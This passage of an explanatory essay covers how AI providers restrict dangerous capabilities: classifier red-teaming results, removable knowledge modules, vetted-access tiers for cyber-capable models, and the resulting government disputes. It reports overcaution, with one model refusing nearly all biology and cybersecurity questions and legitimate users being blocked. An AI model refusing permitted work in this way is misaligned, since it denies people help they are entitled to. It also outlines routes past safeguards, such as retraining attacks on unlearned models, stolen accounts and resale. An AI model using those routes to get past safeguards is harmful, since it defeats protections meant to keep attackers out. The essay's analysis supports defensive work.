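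In the example, the 1% of restricted requests that get through would be 850 requests. That figure is a poor guide to security because attackers keep looking for whatever the classifier misses. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had people attack the final system for more than 1,700 hours. Nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight forbidden questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

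The comparison with the older classifiers is less certain. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on an intermediate version, about half the rate for the 2025 design (13 in 695,000). If the two were equally secure, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would occur about a quarter of the time. Experts outside the paid testing programme also beat a later intermediate version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

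Workarounds that get past the classifier can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two that testers had used cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other, though other workarounds may reduce accuracy less.

### Who gets the false alarms

Errors can fall much more heavily on some users than the average rate suggests. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). But Anthropic had chosen to send most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model so that it could release Fable sooner. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the model-testing company Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators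 counted refusals on about 35% of the tasks. Someone who used Fable for contracts might never have triggered a classifier, while a microbiologist was effectively using a weaker model.

Anthropic later loosened these limits. It said an August update cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests, mostly helping people with everyday health and educational questions. Anthropic said requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. In September, it reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said his users had wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

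Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the reduction in cybersecurity false positives to a rule change: the newer Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software flaws, but still not to develop exploits for them. A classifier that permits more will flag less, even if it is no better at telling requests apart. To judge whether sorting has improved, an outsider would also need to know how many harmful requests get through.

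### Ways to unlock a capability

Once the provider has sorted a request and checked the account, it needs a way to give vetted users more capability than everyone else. The simplest is to relax the classifiers for them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Anthropic can lift safeguards one subject at a time. It planned to give selected biologists Fable without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. With this approach, the provider trains only one model and can restore the safeguards immediately if it loses confidence in a customer. But the public model still contains all the dangerous knowledge, so anyone who gets past the classifiers gets the full capability.

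A provider can instead train a separate variant. OpenAI has done this with its specialist hacking models, including an early one called GPT-5.4-Cyber. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, a secondhand summary, describes it as a more permissive model for defensive work such as analysing programs without their source code. Extra training can make a variant both better at its specialty and more willing to do it. But training a variant doesn't remove anything from the general model, so someone who defeats that model's safeguards might still get much of the same knowledge from it.

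Training the public model without the dangerous material gives much stronger protection. In this method, called data filtering, the developer removes material such as virology papers from the training data, so the model never learns what was in them. Wybitul considers separate filtered models for customers with different access robust but impractical, because a provider might need dozens. If access to each of four subjects is granted separately, there are 2^4 = 16 combinations, and each needs its own training run, which would be too expensive for a leading model.

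Removable modules are meant to give the protection of data filtering with a single training run. Wybitul sketched a purely theoretical design in which the model keeps each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own module, and an outside program checks the user's authorisation whenever a module activates. An attacker who stopped a module from activating to avoid the check would also lose its knowledge. About a year later, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built and tested a related design in which the provider decides beforehand which modules to switch on.

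### How modular pretraining works

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a large collection of documents. Ordinarily, every document can change any of the model's weights, so knowledge of virology ends up scattered among them. Roland and colleagues' method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), controls which weights each document can change.

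A standard language model has a stack of layers, each with a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. If h is the signal entering a layer's core and modules, their combined output is

h_out = E_1(h) + m_2·E_2(h) + … + m_N·E_N(h)

Here E_1 is the core, which is always on, and E_2 to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

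In the main experiment, training followed these rules:

- On general text, the core makes the prediction and learns from its errors. In one batch out of five, on average, a randomly chosen module joins in and learns too. This gets the core used to working with or without the modules.
- On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the errors, but the core and the model's other shared weights learn only about half the time.
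- Modules for other subjects stay off and learn nothing from that batch.

Most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the virology module. After training, the provider can switch the module off for the public and leave it on for a vetted laboratory. A jailbreak can't switch it back on, because the setting is outside the conversation.

Developers have to choose how often the shared weights learn from sensitive text. In a test on small models, freezing these weights whenever the model trained on sensitive text was best for removing sensitive knowledge but hurt performance on general text. Never freezing them gave the best general performance but left much more of that knowledge in place.

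Roland and colleagues compare each version with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. For a given kind of text, they measure what fraction of its training the baseline needed to predict that text as well as the version does. They call this the compute ratio. A ratio of 1 means the version matches the finished baseline, and 0.6 means it does as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through training. Ideally the ratio is at least 1 for general text and permitted subjects, and 0 for removed ones.

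Prediction improves quickly early in training and slowly later, so a model 60% of the way through training may be only slightly worse than the finished one. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean the model has 60% of the baseline's ability.

### Tests against filtering and unlearning

The first experiment used 2 million computer-generated children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues made four of the topics removable and trained models with about 26 million parameters (another word for weights). They compared GRAM with several other methods:

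| Method | General text | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters (LoRA) | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The adapter method trains a model without the sensitive data, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each subject. Unlearning starts from a finished model and trains it to make nearly random predictions on the unwanted subject. The attack in the last column retrains the model on a small sample of the text it is supposed to lack.

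GRAM came very close to data filtering on every measure. Unlearning looked fairly good until the attack, which brought performance on the removed topics almost back to the baseline, so the model had still held the knowledge. GRAM's effect is visible in the model's stories. Given an opening in which a boy named Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home, the model continued with a small glowing alien when its alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

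The second experiment used real dual-use material and models with 800 million parameters. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web text, computer code and scientific papers. Four subjects got removable modules, with about 40 million tokens each:

- virology
- cybersecurity
- nuclear physics
- code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private software

GRAM again kept and removed knowledge about as well as filtering did. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five versions tested (one with only general knowledge and four that each added one subject), while GRAM needed one. GRAM also resisted the retraining attack about as well as filtering, whereas the attack mostly reversed the unlearning.

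That attack used about 500,000 tokens per subject, just over 1% of the model's original training data on that subject. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover part of the knowledge, even from a filtered model. The attack also requires the ability to retrain the model, which ordinary users of a hosted service don't have, so the attack matters more if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

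Adapters did as well as GRAM in the main comparison, but adding four adapters together made the model worse at everything. With all four GRAM modules on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone. One GRAM model can therefore provide all 16 combinations of modules, which matters for a customer who needs two subjects at once.

GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. No developer can accurately label every document in a training collection, so Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and adapters had to treat unlabelled virology papers as general text, and their compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.85. GRAM's was 0.60, though it scored slightly lower on general text (0.96 against 0.99 for filtering). GRAM trains on unlabelled text with every module on, and most of the learning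 from a text seems to happen in the module that already specialises in its subject.

I find this the most promising result in the paper, because filtering depends on good labels. But the labels in this test were missing at random. In practice, developers will probably make most of their mistakes on borderline documents, which may be the ones that matter most for misuse.

### Distance from the largest models

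Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering, and the gap between kept and removed subjects grew with model size. They ran the two largest sizes only once each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on kept virology was unexpectedly high, which they attribute to a change in how they trained that model.

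The growing gap is measured against a baseline of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better in absolute terms at the removed subjects than smaller ones. The absolute level matters to a developer worried about misuse, because a very large model without its virology module could still help an attacker more than a small model trained on virology.

The largest model is also tiny by current standards. It was trained on about 100 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^21 operations by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than 1/3,000 of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 80 times as many parameters.

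These models also only predict text, without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Roland and colleagues don't know whether that training would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules, and they didn't measure whether removing a module stops a model from completing a dangerous task. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, said it had not used GRAM in any production model and wasn't sure it ever would.

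Some knowledge may also be too entangled to separate into modules. Much of virology is ordinary cell biology, so a model that knows cell biology may be able to work out parts of virology. Modules also divide knowledge by subject rather than by danger. The cybersecurity module learned from papers on operating systems, networks and security, so switching it off would deprive people trying to write safer software of useful knowledge. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5.1 permits finding flaws but not exploiting them. Both activities fall within the same subject, so a classifier seems better suited to enforcing the rule. A provider could use modules for knowledge that few customers need and classifiers for everything else.

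On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Roland and colleagues' post asked whether removing knowledge will still be useful once models can learn continually and work out what is missing. An attacker might, for example, give the model a large collection of virology papers. One reply pointed out that the same objection applies to data filtering, and argued that removal would still help because the attacker has to supply the material and pay for the model to process it. The host could also notice the papers and step in before the model gave dangerous instructions. That second protection is missing when someone runs a downloaded copy, because there is no host.

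## Vetting users and admitting them

A provider can build a specialist model or a removable module and still give it to the wrong people. Admission is how a person or organisation becomes a vetted user. In the earlier inequality, it largely determines L, the share of would-be attackers who get in anyway, and C, the cost of vetting.

### Whom to admit

Differential access is a strategy for arranging access to an AI system's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Keeping attackers out is only part of this. Some defenders have permission to use a model but lack the staff or money to do anything with it, and the strategy includes helping them. A developer can choose one of these approaches or mix them:

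| Approach | When it fits | Who gets the capability | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | The model adds little to what attackers can already do | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | The developer has little oversight |
| Manage access | The model helps both sides and could do real damage | Vetted defenders, with more for the most trusted | Vetting is slow and complicated |
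| Deny by default | The model could give a small criminal group the abilities of a state | A handful of defenders | Everyone else is unprepared if attackers get a similar model |

How to vet and admit users depends partly on the model. A developer can grade the model's hacking ability by the human expertise it matches, from a programmer with no security training up to a well-funded state agency, though this grade is only a proxy for risk. If the model matches an apprentice in one area of hacking and a state agency in another, the developer should use the higher grade, much as in Toh and Jain's tiers.

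The choice also depends on the defenders' maturity (how competently and securely they could use the model) and criticality (how much other people depend on them). The maker of a popular operating system scores high on both, so admitting it is an easy decision. A water company may be just as critical but have only two security staff and poorly protected accounts. Giving it the model directly might do little for its defences while creating an account that is easy to steal. It would probably gain more if a competent security supplier used the model on its behalf.

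The developer should also decide what it wants to protect before it chooses users. A model that finds flaws in source code is most useful to people who write software, and one that spots intruders is most useful to people who run networks.

### From invitations to applications

Anthropic started close to "deny by default". It launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders access to Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model.

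In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet security requirements before it got access, so the programme selected for mature security as well as critical code. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not examine the whole list. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the new members included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

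A small programme protects other people only if its members share what they find. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic revised its terms in May so that partners could share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. Until then, the program had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Security professionals can now apply for one of three tiers, all of which include a Mythos model (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Glasswing members moved to the top tier. At the end of November Anthropic announced that verified public-sector security teams in the United States could use the newer Mythos 5.2 (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

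OpenAI started with a wider group when it opened Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justifies vetting users on the grounds that defenders and attackers can send the same request. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, and teams that wanted more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme. Everyone else could still use GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI's monitors sent high-risk traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, *Cyber Safety*).

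By April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that objective checks such as identity verification should guide access, and that no company should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products.

The companies began with different priorities. Glasswing put the most widely used software first, so each admitted organisation could protect a great many people. OpenAI's approach reached small defenders sooner but required it to trust many more people. Their programmes now look fairly similar:

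| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work, such as analysing malicious programs and checking patches | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised attack testing and research into flaws | Organisations |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | The same work with the newest specialist hacking model | Daybreak Red organisations, with separate approval |
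| Anthropic, Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious programs and confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised attack testing and writing exploits | Organisations |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attack testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations |

Under Daybreak, users need a higher tier to get reduced refusals on stronger models. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On GPT-6 Astra, Blue users get reduced refusals only inside an organisation approved for Red, and on GPT-6.2 Astra the request must use Red access. Blue users can still ask both Astra models ordinary questions, with the same safeguards as the public.

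GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates Critical, went first to selected Red customers. Security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were among the early users, according to International Business Times Australia, and OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Red customers within weeks. Google competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for security customers, but it was also a launch partner in Anthropic's Glasswing, so it was a vetted user of a rival's model.

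### Checking the applicant

A small firm that wants a model to write exploits for testing its clients' networks first submits an application. The application names the account the firm will use and describes its team, its work and how it intends to use the model. This establishes only what the firm claims, but the provider can later compare those claims with what the firm does. If a company applied to analyse malicious programs and then used the model to attack bank logins, the provider would have grounds to ask for an explanation.

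The provider then checks the applicant's identity, using know-your-customer checks adapted from banking. A bank must confirm who a customer is, learn enough about their business to know what normal activity looks like, and watch for activity that doesn't fit. OpenAI's version for individuals includes a government ID, identity checks and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A company called Persona carries out the verification. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical photo ID and may ask for a live selfie, and asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*.

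These checks connect an account to a real person or a registered company. That deters some attackers, gives investigators a name, and makes it harder for someone to return after a ban. But the checks don't show what a user intends to do, since a thief can have a valid passport and a person with a clean record can decide to commit a first crime. They also don't show whether the user knows anything about security.

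Evidence of the applicant's role narrows this gap. For Red Team Access, Anthropic accepts a recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw, in the firm's own name. A smaller firm without either can show that it registered at least a year ago, advertises testing services, employs at least two certified testers and has recently worked for a client. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a screenshot usually isn't enough.

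This establishes that the firm has done legitimate work, but the same person can test a client's network with permission one day and a stranger's without it the next. Anthropic asks in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this still relies on the applicant's word. A stronger arrangement, like the delegated credentials described earlier, would tie access to a list of servers that the client itself had approved, though it would add paperwork to every job.

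An honest applicant can fail for reasons outside its control. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risks that someone diverts the capability or compels the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capability on or repurpose it. Identity documents cannot resolve these concerns, because they are predictions about what could happen after admission.

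More thorough checks take longer. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access, where it reviews each applicant with the US government. While an organisation waits for a decision, it can use a lower tier if it qualifies for one.

### Keeping access with the people who passed

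Vetting a person does little good if someone else can log in as them. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to protect their accounts with a hardware passkey, a secret stored on a small physical device that proves the owner's identity to the website. Because the secret never leaves the device, a fake login page can't collect it the way it could collect a password. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September 2026, and its later guidance gives existing members until 1 October. OpenAI says a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, and a member who drops below the required protection can lose access and have to verify again.

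Biometric Update points out that the identity check and the passkey apply at different stages. The check connects a person to an account when they join, and the passkey protects the account at each login. Neither prevents the owner from lending out both the device and the account.

Software that uses a model often logs in with an API key, which works like a password. Anthropic's lowest tier requires organisations to replace these keys at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment in that period will work for three and a half days on average, which is long enough to do harm but much better than if the key never expired. Anthropic planned to stop allowing long-lived keys in this tier after 15 December 2026. Its higher tiers also require staff to undergo background checks and use devices that the organisation controls.

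An approved organisation then has to limit which of its people get access, and for what. Anthropic allows up to 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access, and only people on the team named in the application can join. On most of its products, approval takes effect only when an administrator assigns it to a particular workspace or role. OpenAI's reduced refusals are also off by default, and an approved person has to switch them on for a request. The ordinary safeguards therefore still apply if that person uses the same model to summarise a web page that contains a planted instruction to attack something.

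Some limits apply to every vetted user. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service so that nobody can use it) and mass destruction of data in all its tiers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, it continued to block stealing login details and exploiting other people's systems without permission, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*.

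Approval in one field doesn't carry over to another. A tester with Red Team Access gets the same biology safeguards as anyone else. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, and TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, describes it as one way to get access to that model for biomedical research. Much less is public about how this program vets people. Applicants would have to provide different evidence, since a biologist's employer, laboratory and safety certificates matter more than a record of reported software flaws.

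### How much a tier unlocks

Anthropic has measured the difference between its lower tiers. It gave Opus 5.5 ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, a test of planning and carrying out cyber operations with many stages, and let it try each one five times under the safeguards for each kind of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results:

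| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point in the task | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

A person who cheats their way into Defense Access therefore gets far less than one who cheats their way into Red Team Access. Attempts succeeded 8% of the time with Defense Access and 68% with Red Team Access. This supports Anthropic's decision to review Defense Access applications in days and spend longer on those for Red Team Access. It also means L doesn't have a single value. A provider could tolerate a fairly high L for Defense Access if impostors gain little there, and insist on a very low one where the model will carry out a complete attack.

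The test is limited evidence about misuse because it covers only ten challenges and Anthropic ran it on its own safeguards. A blocked attacker would also rephrase the request or break the task into smaller parts, so 8% is probably too low for someone persistent. But the public result of zero also means that many defenders without approval get no help with this kind of work.

### Giving people results instead of the model

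A provider can vet some users less closely if it gives them a model's output without direct access to the model. Anthropic argued in August that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access and can steer the model towards harm. Its security product, Claude Security, uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot prompt Mythos 5, so they can't ask it for an exploit. Shevlane's DNA-printing laboratories work on the same principle.

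The Cyber Verification Program applies this idea to approved firms that serve other people. Approval normally covers only a firm's own code and systems. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission for each service. In a managed service, the client receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers. It doesn't yet allow products in which the customer can prompt the model freely.

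This could help the water company in the earlier example, which would get a repaired system without guarding a powerful account. It works less well for a researcher with an unusual problem that no product covers. The results themselves can also be dangerous. A list of unpatched flaws in a bank's software is valuable to a thief even if nobody has written the exploits, so the provider still needs to know that the customer has a right to the code it submits.

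Outsiders often can't tell what an approved firm is allowed to do with a model. Data Ingenious, an Indian software company, announced in November that it had access to Mythos 5.2 and planned to use it to look for flaws in its email and AI products. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the company didn't give its access tier or say who on its staff could use the model.

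### Watching vetted users

Monitoring can show how people use their access, which an identity check can't. The provider can compare a firm's requests with its application, notice when an account's behavior changes, and investigate. But the provider sees only the requests. If a tester asks for an exploit and later uses it from another computer against a stranger's server, the request may look exactly like legitimate work.

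Monitoring also requires records, and many companies don't want an AI provider to keep theirs. In June Anthropic announced that it would retain all data from customers' use of its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days, acknowledging that this would be unpopular. In November it introduced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Metz explains how it works in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The customer keeps its prompts and the model's answers on its own cloud service for 30 days and holds the encryption keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud company, occasionally scans the stored data for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert, but Anthropic can't read the conversation that triggered it.

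This should work well when the culprit is a single dishonest employee or a thief using a stolen account, because the customer wants to catch them. It works less well if the customer's management is responsible. Anthropic would know that something had triggered an alert, but it would have to decide whether to withdraw access without seeing the evidence. A 30-day record may also be too short to show a pattern that develops over several months.

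Metz reports that OpenAI is testing a way to run its models that would hide customers' prompts from the company, even during processing. In April, OpenAI had warned that it might limit uses of its permissive models that it couldn't see, especially when customers reached them through another company's platform. Anthropic's programme is restricted on Amazon Bedrock for the same reason, because the cloud service doesn't yet support human review of automated safety alerts.

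A provider that detects misuse can withdraw the user's access. This prevents further requests, but it can't retrieve an exploit the user has already saved, and it has little effect if the user can open another account. Anthropic doesn't serve Russia and has blocked users there. The founder of a technology company told the Russian radio station Kommersant FM (2026) that one of his employees had lost access, registered a new account and carried on working. The founder kept his own access, and suggested that this might be because he had never submitted any documents. Returning is harder in a vetted programme, because everyone has to pass an identity check, which is rarely required for ordinary accounts like these.

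### What the admitted defenders found

Restricting a model to vetted defenders makes sense only if they use it well. Between April and July, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws have so far been rated high or critical in severity. All these figures come from Anthropic.

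The reported numbers of flaws are probably too low, because only some partners answered the survey. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that the count covers 33 organisations, an average of about 3,900 flaws each. Glasswing had roughly 200 members, so the total would be about five times higher if the rest found nearly as many flaws each. That may be too high if the organisations that answered were the ones with the most to report.

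Repairs are far behind the discovery of flaws. Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches released, or about one for every 14 flaws. If those patches took six months to produce, fixing everything at the same rate would take about seven years. The real time should be shorter, because one patch can fix several flaws and organisations are still learning how to work faster. Even so, Anthropic said in June that it expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Most of the flaws that vetted defenders have found could still be unpatched when their head start ends.

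OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Cyber have a little more outside support. By OpenAI's count, its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity.

Neither set of results measures the benefit of these models over older ones, because the published totals don't include a comparison with what the same teams could have found using public models and ordinary scanning tools.

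### Insiders, stolen accounts and resale

An attacker can get a restricted capability without deceiving the vetters if they already work for an approved organisation, take over someone else's account, or buy access from a person who has it.

Insiders are the hardest to exclude because they are who they claim to be. If each of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations filled the 25 places that Specialized Access allows, about 5,000 people would be able to use the least restricted tier. If one in 1,000 of them would misuse it (an invented figure), there would be five such insiders, all of whom would pass any identity check. Limiting the number of users reduces this risk directly. Background checks and monitoring also help, and an employer can require a second person to approve the most dangerous work.

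Hardware passkeys and short-lived keys are the main defences against account theft. They protect the login but not necessarily the computer, so an intruder who has taken over a tester's laptop may be able to use the model while the tester is logged in. GPT-6 Cyber's restriction to approved networks wouldn't prevent this if the laptop is on one of them. Monitoring might detect the change in behaviour.

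OpenAI bans vetted users from reselling access, passing on other people's requests or building the capability into something outsiders can use. Anthropic can remove a firm that serves customers without approval. A hidden reseller is difficult to detect from any one request, but its overall usage record differs from that of one security team because it combines dozens of customers with different habits and working hours. On the general service, where checks are lighter, resale is a substantial business. Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, cites an estimate that Russians spend 100 to 150 million roubles a month on foreign AI models through Chinese intermediaries.

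Vetting can also fail. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. In its guidance, OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts were affected or whether anyone who should have failed the check had passed. It apologises to those who lost access, so the error at least inconvenienced legitimate users.

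Improving one check has a limited effect when attackers have several ways in. Suppose that a determined attacker has a 5% chance of passing the vetting with a false application, a 10% chance of getting hold of an approved account and a 15% chance of finding a reseller. These figures are invented, and the chances are independent. The attacker gets in unless all three attempts fail, so

L = 1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 0.27

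A perfect identity check would eliminate false applications but would only reduce L to about 0.24. Ending resale would reduce it to about 0.15. A provider that keeps adding questions to its application form may therefore be annoying honest applicants for little benefit. In the earlier example, where the restriction broke even at an L of 0.35, it would be worthwhile without either improvement, but not if another company's model gave attackers an easy fourth route.

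### What the known leaks say about L

Vedomosti calculated from Anthropic's share prospectus that customers the company later judged to be breaking its rules may have brought in $1.66 to $2.33 billion between January and September 2026, or 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion revenue. These customers came from all over the world.

The 5% to 7% figure is a share of revenue, while L is a share of attackers, so the figure can't be used as an estimate of L. Anthropic was looking for violations that included using Claude from a country it doesn't serve, reselling access and training a competing model on Claude's answers. A Russian accountant who used Claude for spreadsheets would count as a violator, although she posed no danger. A criminal who bought one month's access and wrote a single exploit would add almost nothing to the total. The calculation also leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch.

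Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers. If the violators were all accountants and no attacker got in, L would be 0. If all 100 got in on cheap subscriptions that nobody noticed, L would be 1. The share of revenue could be 6% in both cases.

The figure also covers Anthropic's whole business, most of which required no vetting, so it doesn't show how many people would get through the checks for Red Team Access. It shows that rules about who may use a general service failed to keep out many paying customers, at least until Anthropic tightened enforcement in August and September.

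In the same report, Ivan Kopylov, technical lead at the Russian company MWS AI, gave figures that seem to point the other way. He said that about nine in ten active accounts of Russian users had faced restrictions, and that fewer than 5% of the users Anthropic asked to confirm their identity had succeeded. This success rate isn't L either. Most of those users were presumably not attackers, and many may have failed because their documents showed they were in a country Anthropic excludes. An attacker with a passport from an accepted country wouldn't have that problem. Some of those who failed may also have returned on new accounts, as the employee in Kommersant FM's interview did.

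A provider could get a better estimate by hiring people to apply under false pretences, without telling the reviewers, and counting how many get in. Unlike the revenue figure and the pass rate, this would measure whether people who intend to deceive the vetters can do so. The result would apply only to the kinds of deception the testers tried, and small tests would leave a lot of doubt. If none of 100 false applications succeeded, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Stolen accounts and resale would need separate tests.

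## Who decides who gets access

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI themselves chose the vetted users of their restricted models. That month the US government forced Anthropic to cut off access to two new models and asked OpenAI to hold back another, which only about 20 customers could use at first. Both companies already had capability thresholds and vetting programmes, so the dispute was mostly about whether the companies or the government should have the final say.

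### June 2026 in order

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners together with the government. Under one clause, none of this authorizes compulsory licensing.

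The order places the 30 days before release to trusted partners, so vetted defenders could have to wait too. Press reports often described the period instead as a review before public release. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

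On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), no foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could apply for licences to make exceptions. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter as applying "until further notice" and mentions a threat of criminal and civil penalties.

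Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for certain exports. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of this concern. Both accounts can be true, since Lutnick could name a danger without giving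 evidence for it.

David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, traced officials' concern to April, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington to describe what the first Mythos model could do. In a podcast quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, Sacks blamed Amodei for the alarm but conceded that there was "some truth to it".

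### Whether the directive had a factual basis

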